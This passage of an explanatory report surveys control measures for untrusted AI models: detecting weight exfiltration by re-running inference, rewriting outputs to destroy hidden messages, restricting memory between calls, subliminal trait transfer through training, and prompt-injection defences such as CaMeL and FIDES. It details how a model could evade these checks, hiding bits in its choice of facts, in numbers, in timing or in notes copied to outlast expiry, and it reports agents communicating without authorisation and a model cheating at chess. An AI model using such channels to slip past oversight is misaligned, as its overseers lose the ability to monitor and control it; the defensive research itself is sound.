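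Some differences between runs are unavoidable, even without tampering. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order depends on details such as how many requests a processor is handling at once. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times and found that the responses split at about 5% of the points they reached. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the responses split at only 0.2% of the points. An operator who controls the hardware can therefore make it much harder for an attacker to pass off tampering as ordinary variation.

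The trusted server accepts any token that an honest run could plausibly have produced. If it would accept |*A*ₜ| different tokens at position *t*, an attacker who wants to avoid detection can send at most log₂|*A*ₜ| bits there. The limit for the whole answer is the sum of these logarithms:

log₂|*A*₁| + log₂|*A*₂| + log₂|*A*₃| + …

When only one token is acceptable, the logarithm is zero and the attacker can't send anything. This applies the counting rule for short lists of answers to each token, so it holds for any hiding method.

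Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four openly available models, using 500 prompts from real conversations and up to 500 tokens per response. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%. An attacker who could have stolen a one-terabyte model in about a day would instead need more than 200 days.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates. The abstract says the rate is below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false flags at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Either could be too many if a person had to investigate each flag.

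### Making the alarm usable

A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found that false alarms were a serious problem. Across four models, 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens were honest mismatches, and between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one. The study also tested an alarm that went off at the first token the earlier method would class as dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 responses, yet never detected an attacker who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this alarm was only one simple way to use their method.

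Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the alarm with a running score that combines evidence from many responses. The score starts at 1. A response with a suspicious mismatch raises it, and any other response lowers it or leaves it unchanged. A mismatch counts for more if the expected token should have won clearly, because rounding rarely explains those cases. The researchers calibrated these changes on honest responses so that honest traffic does not raise the score on average. Honest traffic then has at most a one in 200 chance of pushing the score to 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another one in 200 chance for unlucky calibration brings the limit on the total false-alarm risk to 1%.

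This guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, so the operator has to recalibrate after changing the software or the kind of work. In the tests, no honest stream set off the alarm. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught it in every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 responses.

An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because it can restrict its changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. On one model, the monitor caught this attacker in every stream when it sent 0.026 bits per token. On another, the monitor caught it in none of the streams at 0.030 bits per token, because honest runs of that model had more mismatches.

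### How much can still get through

In the tests by Rinberg and colleagues, the software chose each token from at most the 50 most likely options. Without a check, an attacker who kept to that rule could send at most 500 × log₂ 50, or about 2,800 bits, in a 500-token answer. The real figure would be lower, because an attacker who wants to look normal cannot use unlikely tokens as often as likely ones.

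Rinberg and colleagues also proved a tighter bound for a receiver who does not know the seed. Suppose a fraction *p* of positions have *q* acceptable tokens and the rest have only one. The attacker can send at most about *p* × log₂ *q* bits per token, plus a small margin. Based on their experiments, they suggest *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, which gives 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits for the whole answer.

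The table compares these limits with the results of the two studies, assuming that the 0.5% is a share of the roughly 16 bits per token that an attacker could send with the whole vocabulary.

| Situation | Bits per token | Bits in 500 tokens | Answers needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, any token in the vocabulary | About 16 | 8,000 | 1 |
| No check, the 50 likeliest tokens | 5.64 | 2,822 | 1 |
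| Limit of 0.5% under Rinberg and colleagues' check | 0.08 | 40 | 4 |
| Rate missed by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor on one model | 0.03 | 15 | 9 |
| Tighter bound, receiver without the seed | 0.02 | 10 | 13 |

These leaks are tiny compared with a model's weights but large compared with an encryption key. Re-running is therefore a good defence against bulk theft but a weak one against leaks of short secrets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reach the same conclusion about short secrets.

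The figure of 10 bits is also the least certain in the table. The proof assumes that the positions with a choice of tokens occur independently, that the attacker has time to try only a limited number of alternatives, and that the software derives each random choice partly from the tokens before it. Rinberg and colleagues call their description of acceptable tokens very simplified and note that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties than usual.

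The approach also depends on protecting the equipment around the model. The attacker must not be able to alter the records, choose the seeds or predict which answers the trusted server will check. If those conditions hold, the server can check a fairly small sample. When 1% of answers contain hidden messages, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. The check covers only the text, so the operator has to deal separately with messages sent through the timing of answers.

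### When the model is the sender

Re-running the model does not detect a message that the model itself put in its answer. The trusted server uses the same weights, input and seed, so it reproduces every token, including the message, and the check passes. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. The same limitation applies to any other information the model might reveal this way.

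The low figures in the table do not apply here either. They count the tokens that an honest run of the model could have produced, but an untrusted model determines what an honest run produces. How much it can hide is limited by how many different answers the reader would accept, and for a page of prose that number is enormous. Notes that a model leaves for its own later calls have the same weakness.

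Asking the model for several answers with different seeds would not show whether it is hiding a message. A model sending a message would have to make certain choices the same way whatever the seed. But honest models also make many choices consistently, because they have learned that one word fits best.

A more informative test changes the secret instead of the seed. Suppose a model can see a password while it writes a report that should not depend on it. The operator can run the task twice with the same seed and two dummy passwords. If the reports differ by more than rounding can explain, the password influenced the text. This is Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test applied to a single pair of runs.

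The test can give false alarms. Everything in a model's input slightly shifts its probabilities, so changing the password can change the wording even when the model is hiding nothing. For comparison, the operator would have to measure how much the text changes when some other irrelevant detail changes. A model might also send messages so rarely that a few test runs could easily miss them. And the test doesn't work for secrets that the answer should depend on, such as the contracts in a report about contracts. Where the test is possible, removing the secret from the input is easier.

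### Rewriting the text

During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out anything that looked sensitive, such as long strings of digits. They also often deleted innocent-looking sentences or paragraphs at random, which could destroy a hidden message even if the censors hadn't noticed it.

An operator can similarly have a trusted program rewrite everything the model produces before anyone else sees it. Metere argues for destroying hidden messages instead of detecting them, because the best hiding methods are undetectable by design. Rewriting also doesn't require comparing the output with text known to contain no hidden messages. The operator only has to decide what the reader needs from the text, and can discard the rest.

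Hopper, von Ahn and Langford analyzed how well a warden can block hidden messages by changing letters within agreed limits, such as keeping the meaning the same. For each possible replacement letter, there is some probability that an original letter is one the warden could turn into it. The highest of these probabilities is δ. If δ is 1, the warden can replace every letter Alice writes with the same one, and no message survives. If δ is less than 1, some messages can survive, but a hiding method that has to work for every kind of letter can send at most log₂(1/δ) bits per letter.

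Suppose a report can have eight meanings, each with 1,000 possible wordings, and all 8,000 versions are equally likely. The model can hide about 13 bits in its choice of version. If the rewriter always uses one standard wording for each meaning, only eight versions remain. Then δ is 1/8, and the model can send only 3 bits, because the rewriter has removed the roughly 10 bits that depended on wording.

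This example assumes that the rewriter completely ignores the original wording. A program that replaces some words with synonyms, or paraphrases one sentence at a time, leaves other features of the model's text unchanged. The operator should therefore count the different texts the rewriter can produce, rather than measure how much it changes each one.

### Metere's measurements

Metere built a system that rewrites an AI agent's outgoing messages and measured how much hidden information survived. The system removes invisible characters, standardises the formatting and then replaces variations in wording with a single standard form. To test each hiding method, Metere hid random bits in ordinary messages, passed the messages through the system and tried to recover the bits. The surviving information, or residual capacity, is the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered bits.

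With every stage of the system on, the measured residual capacity was zero for every text method in the benchmark. In a separate test of four methods based on word choice and grammar, the receiver recovered almost everything when there was no defence. After the text was rewritten, the receiver was right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The default settings reduced capacity by only 60% on average, because several stages recorded suspicious messages without changing them. Messages hidden with four of the methods got through intact, although the system flagged them in every trial. Metere chose these settings so that the system would not damage legitimate messages when a company first installed it. An operator with an untrusted model should not rely on the defaults, because a hidden message has already left by the time anyone reads the record.

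Even the results for the full system are weak evidence about a capable model. Metere's company makes the product, and the samples were small, with 20 trials for each text method in the main benchmark and 40 in the test of wording. A more serious problem is that the 15 hiding methods, which covered text, images and audio, were fixed in advance. A real sender could study the defence and choose a method it does not affect.

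In Metere's tests on images, one setting of the filter reduced a simple sender's success to chance, but a sender that knew about the filter and adjusted its method slightly got every bit through. Metere then chose a stronger setting that stopped both. The text benchmark included no sender that adapted in this way, so a result of zero means only that the system defeated the methods tested.

The system can also use another language model to completely rephrase each message. This should remove many more kinds of variation than a list of rules can, but Metere did not measure it, because the model's output varies and the benchmark had to be repeatable. Rephrasing adds the risk that the model will follow instructions contained in the message, although a fixed prompt tells it to treat the message only as data. Another new risk is that the system sends the original message unchanged if the rephrasing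 model is unavailable, whereas a well-designed guard would block it.

If the rephrasing model is another copy of the untrusted model, it might recognise a hidden message and preserve it. A less capable model that the operator trusts would be safer, even if its prose is worse.

### Why choices of meaning survive

A rewriter has to keep the content the reader needs, and an untrusted model can also hide a message in its choice of that content. If a report recommends one of four equally good suppliers, a faithful rewriter has to keep the recommendation, and that choice can carry 2 bits.

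Metere ran into the same limit with images. A picture's overall brightness can carry information, but making every picture equally bright would ruin them. So the filter rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which can still carry up to 3 bits per image.

Longer texts contain many more such choices. Suppose a model has to summarise a contract in ten points, and a reader would be satisfied with any ten from a list of thirty. The model can choose from about 30 million selections, so its choice can carry almost 25 bits. This information would survive even if a rewriter put the points in a standard order and reworded every sentence. It is enough to send a six-digit code, which takes about 20 bits.

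The operator can't fix this by making the rewriter more aggressive. Dropping some of the points at random would disrupt the message, but it would also make the summary worse, and the model could repeat the message across several reports. A rewriter that chose its own ten points would have to read the contract and judge what mattered, which was the job the operator wanted the untrusted model to do.

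Rewriting works best where the wording doesn't matter and the facts leave little room for choice, as in a summary of test results. It works poorly for software and legal drafting, where small changes of wording can alter what the text does. A rewriter that must preserve a program's exact behaviour can rename variables and standardise the layout, but it can't safely replace the overall design the model chose.

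For a summary, the operator can remove the model's largest choice by listing in the instructions the ten points that every summary must cover. The model then can't use its selection of points to convey the 25 bits, though it still decides what to write about each point.

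## Restricting memory between calls

A hidden message has no effect until something reads it, and the reader may be a later call of the same model. Memory is anything one call writes that a later call can read. Without memory, a model can't resume a plan, build on earlier attempts or pass advice to later calls. Removing all memory is difficult because it includes much more than a notes file.

### The forms memory takes

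| Form | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (the transcript of the current task) | The model, its tools and its users | The next call in the same task | Usually until the task ends |
| Notes files | The model | Any call with access to the folder | Until someone deletes them |
| Stored user memory (facts an assistant keeps about a person) | The model, or a program that summarises its conversations | Later calls for the same person | Until the person or the operator deletes it |
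| Search index | A program that adds documents, including ones the model wrote | Any call whose search finds the entry | Until someone removes the entry |
| Caches | The serving software, using text from earlier calls | Calls that share the cache, mainly through timing | Until the software discards the entry, usually soon |
| Code the model wrote | The model | Later calls that edit or run the code | As long as the program stays in use |
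| Training on the model's outputs | The developer | Every call of the newly trained model | As long as anyone uses that model or its successors |

Caches, code and training are easy to overlook because nobody set them up as memory. An agent that isn't allowed to keep notes can still leave a comment in the code it is editing, and the next agent to edit that code will read it. Systems also copy information from one store to another. If a program saves a summary of a transcript to user memory and then adds the summary to a search index, deleting the transcript leaves both copies of the summary in place.

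An agent needs its transcript to know what it has already done, so "no memory" for an agent means that nothing is kept after the task ends. For a job that takes one call, such as labelling a contract, it can mean that nothing is kept after the call.

### What agents lose without memory

The loss from restricting memory depends mostly on whether earlier tasks contain anything useful for later ones. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (Son, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of cooperating agents on unrelated questions, with and without a store of its earlier reasoning. Across eight comparisons, with 100 questions in each version, the store raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1 to +4.6, so the true effect could be zero. A small effect is unsurprising, because every question came with its own evidence and the system could find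 a similar earlier record for only 24% of them.

Son and colleagues also show how easily such tests go wrong. One of their comparisons at first showed a 37-point benefit from memory. They found that they had fixed a fault in the program that read the answers, but only in the version with memory. When both versions used the same program, the benefit was one point.

Memory helps much more when tasks resemble each other. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested agents on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Over ten rounds, the agents added records of practice tasks to their memory, and the researchers tested them on new tasks with the memory frozen. Agents that stored records of past attempts had success rates 5 to 23 percentage points higher than a basic agent without such memory, depending on the model and the kind of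 task. The largest gain was on household tasks, where Gemma-4-31B's success rate rose from 72.7% to 96.0%.

The loss is also large when the answer lies in an earlier conversation. *AI YOU Town* (2026) tested models on 300 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark for recalling long conversations. Removing all memory cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.628 to 0.417 and Qwen-3.6-Max's from 0.641 to 0.429. In *RecMem* (2026), removing one of a system's three memory layers lowered its score on the same benchmark from 81.1 to 51.9.

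These benchmarks mostly test recall, which is easier than using what one remembers. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks whose later steps depend on earlier sessions. In one kind, an agent plans a group trip, and each new traveller may ask to join a dinner that the agent arranged for someone else. Agents with almost perfect scores on recall tests did poorly on *MemoryArena*. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tried several types of memory on the travel tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Every type scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with credit for partly correct plans. Removing memory does little harm to performance if the model would fail anyway.

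An operator whose tasks are unrelated can therefore probably remove memory without losing much. Removing it substantially hurts repetitive work, and projects that span several sessions require some form of memory.

### Six restrictions, from strict to loose

The strictest choice is to give the model no memory, so that every task starts from the same state. This also makes tests more informative, because a model that accumulates notes can end up in a state that nobody tested. But removing memory does little to stop a leak through the model's answers, so the operator still needs to limit the number of answers. Suppose every call can read a 128-bit key and leak one bit of it. With memory, the model could keep track of its progress and finish in 128 calls. Without memory, it could use something the recipient also sees, such as the contract number, to determine which bit to send. If this amounts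 to choosing at random, some bits will repeat, and sending them all will take about 700 calls on average.

*Read-only reference material*, such as a style guide or a list of common errors, restores some of the lost usefulness. Every call gets the same help, and no call can leave information for later ones. But people have to write and update the material, and careless updates can let information pass between calls again. If an engineer pastes the model's own tips into the guide, for example, later calls will read what earlier ones wrote.

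With *fixed fields*, the model can write to memory only by filling in a form. A coding agent might record which of 40 files it finished last, one of four statuses, and whether the tests passed. There are 320 possible records, so each holds at most 8.3 bits. If each record replaces the previous one, a later call can never read more than that. If the records accumulate, 100 of them can hold 832 bits, enough for six 128-bit encryption keys. The drawback is that the form's designer has to decide in advance what is worth remembering, so an agent that discovers an unexpected fault has nowhere to record it.

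Notes in free prose can record unexpected events, but they can also hide messages. Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026), in *StegoMemory*, recovered a hidden secret exactly in a later session in 20.1% of 14,000 trials, though they warn that this does not show that every system with persistent memory is open to practical data theft. A *trusted model can rewrite the notes* before any later call reads them, and may notice a plan written openly. As with reports, rewriting can destroy messages hidden in the wording but not those hidden in the choice of facts. The operator can give the untrusted model less choice of facts by having the trusted model write its own notes from the task record, keeping what happened and leaving out the untrusted model's advice.

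An operator may be able to ban self-written advice without making the agent less useful. Wang and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and task, and in seven of them, storing records of past attempts worked better than storing the lessons the agent drew from those attempts. With Llama-4-Scout, ExpeL, a method that stores general rules, succeeded on 7.2% of household tasks, compared with 29.3% for the agent without memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that a wrong rule shapes what the agent does, and the agent later draws the same wrong rule from the record of its actions. Their own design, which keeps the records but discards the agent's guidance after each task, came first in seven of the nine combinations. This design is not a security measure, because the records include actions the model chose, and the model can encode a message in those choices.

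*Storage separated by task* lets the model write any notes during a task but keeps them where no other task can read them. Copies of the model can't pool what they know, and a plan can't spread from one task to the next. A plan can still develop within a task, so the restriction does little if one task lasts for months. The agent also can't use lessons from similar tasks. Separation has to cover every service the agents share, because OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when agents noticed a note that another had left as external memory.

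*Expiry* is the loosest restriction. It is meant to stop a model from waiting months for an opportunity, but the model can get around it by copying notes. If notes expire after 30 days, a call on day 29 can copy an old note into a new one that lasts another 30 days. To prevent this, each new note would have to inherit the earliest expiry date of any note its writer had read. It is simpler to wipe everything on a fixed date, when no call is running.

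The operator should delete the notes with a separate program instead of asking the model to forget them. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested such requests on GPT-5.6-Luna with the whole history still in its input. The model scored 84.4% for retaining information but only 26.8% for forgetting it on request.

### What wiping memory cannot remove

Wiping memory between calls doesn't change the model's weights, or any aims and habits that training put there. The model can still work out the same plan again. Suppose it forms a harmful plan in one call in 1,000, with no help from earlier calls. Then 10,000 calls will produce about ten such plans, with or without a wipe. The wipe only prevents the model from finding and improving those plans in later calls.

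If the tasks stay the same, the plans are likely to be similar, since the same weights are responding to similar input. Separate copies can even arrive at a common plan without exchanging messages. OpenAI's agents, for instance, soon replaced the message board they had lost. An operator who finds a harmful plan in a model's notes should look for whatever prompted it, such as an impossible task or a hint about how the operator grades answers, and remove that along with the plan.

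Before wiping anything, the operator should copy the notes to a place that only people can read. The notes may be the best evidence that a plan existed.

### Training as memory

If a developer trains a model on an untrusted model's outputs, those outputs affect every later call of the new model. Wiping notes, caches or indexes does not erase this form of memory. Removing suspicious outputs before training may not be enough to prevent it, because research on *subliminal learning* shows that one model can pick up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

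Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then train a "student" on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model, but it never sees the owl instruction. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

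The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training adjusted all of its weights, and 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Developers often use these adapters because they take little compute to train. Adding new examples also strengthened the effect, but repeating the old ones did not have the same result.

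Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights, without these adapters, can also pass on the preference, but needs far more data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced the effect without adapters, in a small model. These results make the claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) look too strong. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued there that the effect is a fragile by-product of the adapters, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

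Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one setting, students mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, they did so in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when it began with none. A test for inherited traits could therefore miss most of what a student has picked up if it uses different instructions from the training.

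Traits more worrying than a favourite animal can spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could not win honestly, then trained students on number sequences it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that did not have the habit. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others, although their training data contained neither names nor French. Such a conditional habit is easy to miss because tests may never include the condition that triggers it.

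In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text. The French habit also passed through text, but more weakly and with 50 times as much data. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as a measure of how often it happens in practice. They did not test whether a model's hidden long-term aims can spread this way.

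*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in models that process images as well as text. Preferences for animals and faces can pass between these models, though the strength varied with the preference, the model and how the teacher generated its numbers.

### Why a shared starting model matters

In the original experiments, a preference passed between copies of one model but not between different models. Later results are mostly consistent with this. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student from the same starting model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting score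 rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a similar experiment, a student from a different model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had no special training.

Copies of a model share both their random starting weights and the order of their original training data. Tang and colleagues separated these two factors. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students became more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and how large the effect was for those students.

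| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Starting the student from a different model than the teacher greatly weakens the effect but does not always eliminate it. This gives much less protection if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. With that method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for copies of the same model, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of their detailed results come from very small models with simple preferences, so the exact figures may not apply to the models companies use.

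Companies usually improve a model by training it on its own outputs or by training its successor from the same starting point. The risk of passing on traits is greatest in these cases.

### What this means for filtering

Filters usually look for bad examples, but a trait may not be present in any single example. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies. These random numbers produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in their smallest models and 5% to 36% in larger models. At least part of the preference therefore lay in how often ordinary numbers appeared across the whole dataset, which nobody could discover by reading the examples one at a time.

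Richer text is no easier to clean. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filtering and paraphrasing ordinary answers failed to remove a planted preference, even when the student came from a different model family. According to Feng and colleagues, later research traced this to subtle hints in the text that people and AI models can often spot. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for filters designed to detect those hints.

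An untrusted model can also affect training without writing any of the training text. Feng and colleagues studied a method that uses a biased teacher's probabilities to select examples from an existing dataset. Student models trained on the selected examples can pick up the bias. An operator who lets an untrusted model choose or grade training data therefore gives it a way to write to memory.

The safest policy is not to train on an untrusted model's outputs or selections. A developer who has to train on them should start from a different model than the untrusted one did, and use only the text, not the probabilities. It would also help to train a second student on a trusted model's answers to the same prompts and compare the two students, including under the exact instructions used in training. This comparison will reveal only the traits the developer tests for.

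## Limiting what the model sends back and what it hears in return

A model without memory can still do harm if another program acts on its answer, and it can learn from whatever the operator sends back. Security engineers have built several systems that restrict a model's answers, mostly to protect AI assistants from malicious emails and web pages. Work on restricting feedback is more theoretical and mostly concerns Oracles and similar hypothetical systems.

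### Two models and a controller

An assistant that reads email is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox. Training has made models better at ignoring such instructions, but not immune to them.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both models and stores their results.

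Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it under a name such as VAR1. It then sends a command to have the quarantined model summarize VAR1. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives only the names, so instructions in the email can't reach it.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model. This is a typed return, and later designs rely on it much more heavily. Willison called the overall solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

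### One request through CaMeL

The two-model design doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the data that the quarantined model returns. If that model looks up an address in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the wrong one. The privileged model then uses the wrong address in an otherwise correct action. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind tackled this problem with CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from.

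Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting and says that Bob's address is in the latest email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. Nobody has opened the email yet, so its contents can't add a step to the plan.
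2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. It attaches tags that record the email's source and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives this address the same tags as the email it came from.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address and its tags against a policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and Bob is one of them, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

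Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. Tracking where data came from can reduce these requests. In tests described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), it cut them by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) added a check before the program runs. It converts the plan into a simplified model of every path the plan could take, then tests those paths against rules. For example, a rule might let an agent disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team has approved it. The simplification can make the system reject some safe plans. When a plan fails, the system describes the path that broke the rule to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

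### Typed returns

For some tasks, the planner, the model that chooses the actions, needs information about the untrusted text. For instance, whether it should create a calendar event depends on whether an email proposes a meeting.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that handles this by ranking types of answer according to how much information they can carry. A yes or no ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy can let a yes or no derived from an untrusted email influence an important action, while blocking free text from the same email. In the calendar example, the planner receives only a yes or no on whether the email proposes a meeting. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar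 without reading it.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allowed whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers, choices from a preset list, and short arrays of these. They built three agents to measure the cost:

| Task | What the quarantined model returned | Success without and with the defence | Successful attacks without and with the defence |
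|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | A list of time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | The kind of bug, the size of the repair and the relevant lines of code | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

Typed returns barely reduced performance when the planner needed only a few numbers or time slots. They reduced it by 23 percentage points in bug fixing, where the description of the problem often matters. In that test, the defence restricted only what the quarantined model passed on, so the model could still run commands and read error messages in its own copy of the software.

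### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace messaging) settings, along with attacks that try to hijack the agent. Costa and colleagues tested several planners on it using GPT-4o. The table leaves out attacks that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful, and the last column averages the four settings.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
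|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policy checks | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary planner, policy checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| Planner that never sees untrusted data, policy checks | 0 | 45.9% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 50.0% |

The policy checks were enough to stop every attack, even with the ordinary planner. They also made the system less useful, and FIDES recovered part of that loss. It recovered more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. With o1 and policy checks, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner.

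These tests do not measure the drawbacks of typed returns, because Costa and colleagues left typed returns out as unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The need for them varies greatly by setting. The right actions depended on the content of the data in 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but that prompt injection is not fully solved. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models and a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They used no policies, so the results reflect only the separation of plans from data. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

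Every remaining attack succeeded because one agent included text it had treated as data in its instructions to another agent. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent individually can't secure a system of several agents if any of their tools returns untrusted data.

CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate on a separate set of 112 professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

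### When the model is the adversary

The designers of these systems wanted to protect an honest model from hostile data. Costa and colleagues state that they assume the language models are trustworthy. An untrusted planner can write a harmful plan, and CaMeL will carry out any part that the policies allow. The operator therefore needs a trusted planner and should use the untrusted model only in quarantine. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model in both roles, which would not work here because the untrusted model would also do the planning.

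This reverses the usual division of labour. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that the quarantined model could be the smaller one, because extracting data is easier than planning. But operators often want to use an untrusted model because it is more capable than any trusted model available. Putting a weaker model in charge would probably reduce performance more than the tests above suggest, since CaMeL generally had a larger effect on weaker models.

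The quarantine itself should still work against a hostile model. Prompt injection can already give an attacker control of the quarantined model's answers, so a well-designed system doesn't rely on those answers being honest. Willison expected the quarantined model to have "the potential to go rogue at any moment". But an untrusted model may be hostile in every call, not just when it reads a malicious email, and it may be able to exploit weaknesses that an outside attacker couldn't.

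Variables are one such weakness. The planner never reads the quarantined model's summary, but the user does, and the summary can contain a hidden message. FIDES limits where the system can send confidential data, but an observer can still learn something from the order or timing of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee that also covered the order of actions, but thought it would be too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal language for describing agents, reports further weaknesses in CaMeL's defences.

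Typed returns can also carry more information than they seem to. Jacob and colleagues allow whole numbers because a number can't give the planner an instruction. But a number can carry a message to anyone who knows how to decode it, and a large enough number can encode an entire file. Their bug report form offers 52 kinds of bug, three sizes of repair and eight roles for each region of code. If the software has 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a report that lists four regions can carry about 135 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The operator should therefore limit the range of every number and the length of every list.

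A false answer can do harm even if it has the right form. A quarantined model could give a dangerous product perfect review scores, and Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent this kind of deception. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly note that untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan the system follows. When an untrusted model supplies the data, it chooses the branch, so the operator should check that every branch would be acceptable if the model chose it maliciously. A tool like CaMeLoT could help because it examines every path, but it can only detect violations of rules that somebody has written.

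*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a more relevant test for an untrusted model. The test assumes the model is already compromised and inserts the harmful action directly, instead of trying to persuade the model with an injected instruction. This shows whether the system blocks forbidden actions even when the model cooperates fully with the attacker, but not whether a model can cause harm through actions the system allows.

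### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

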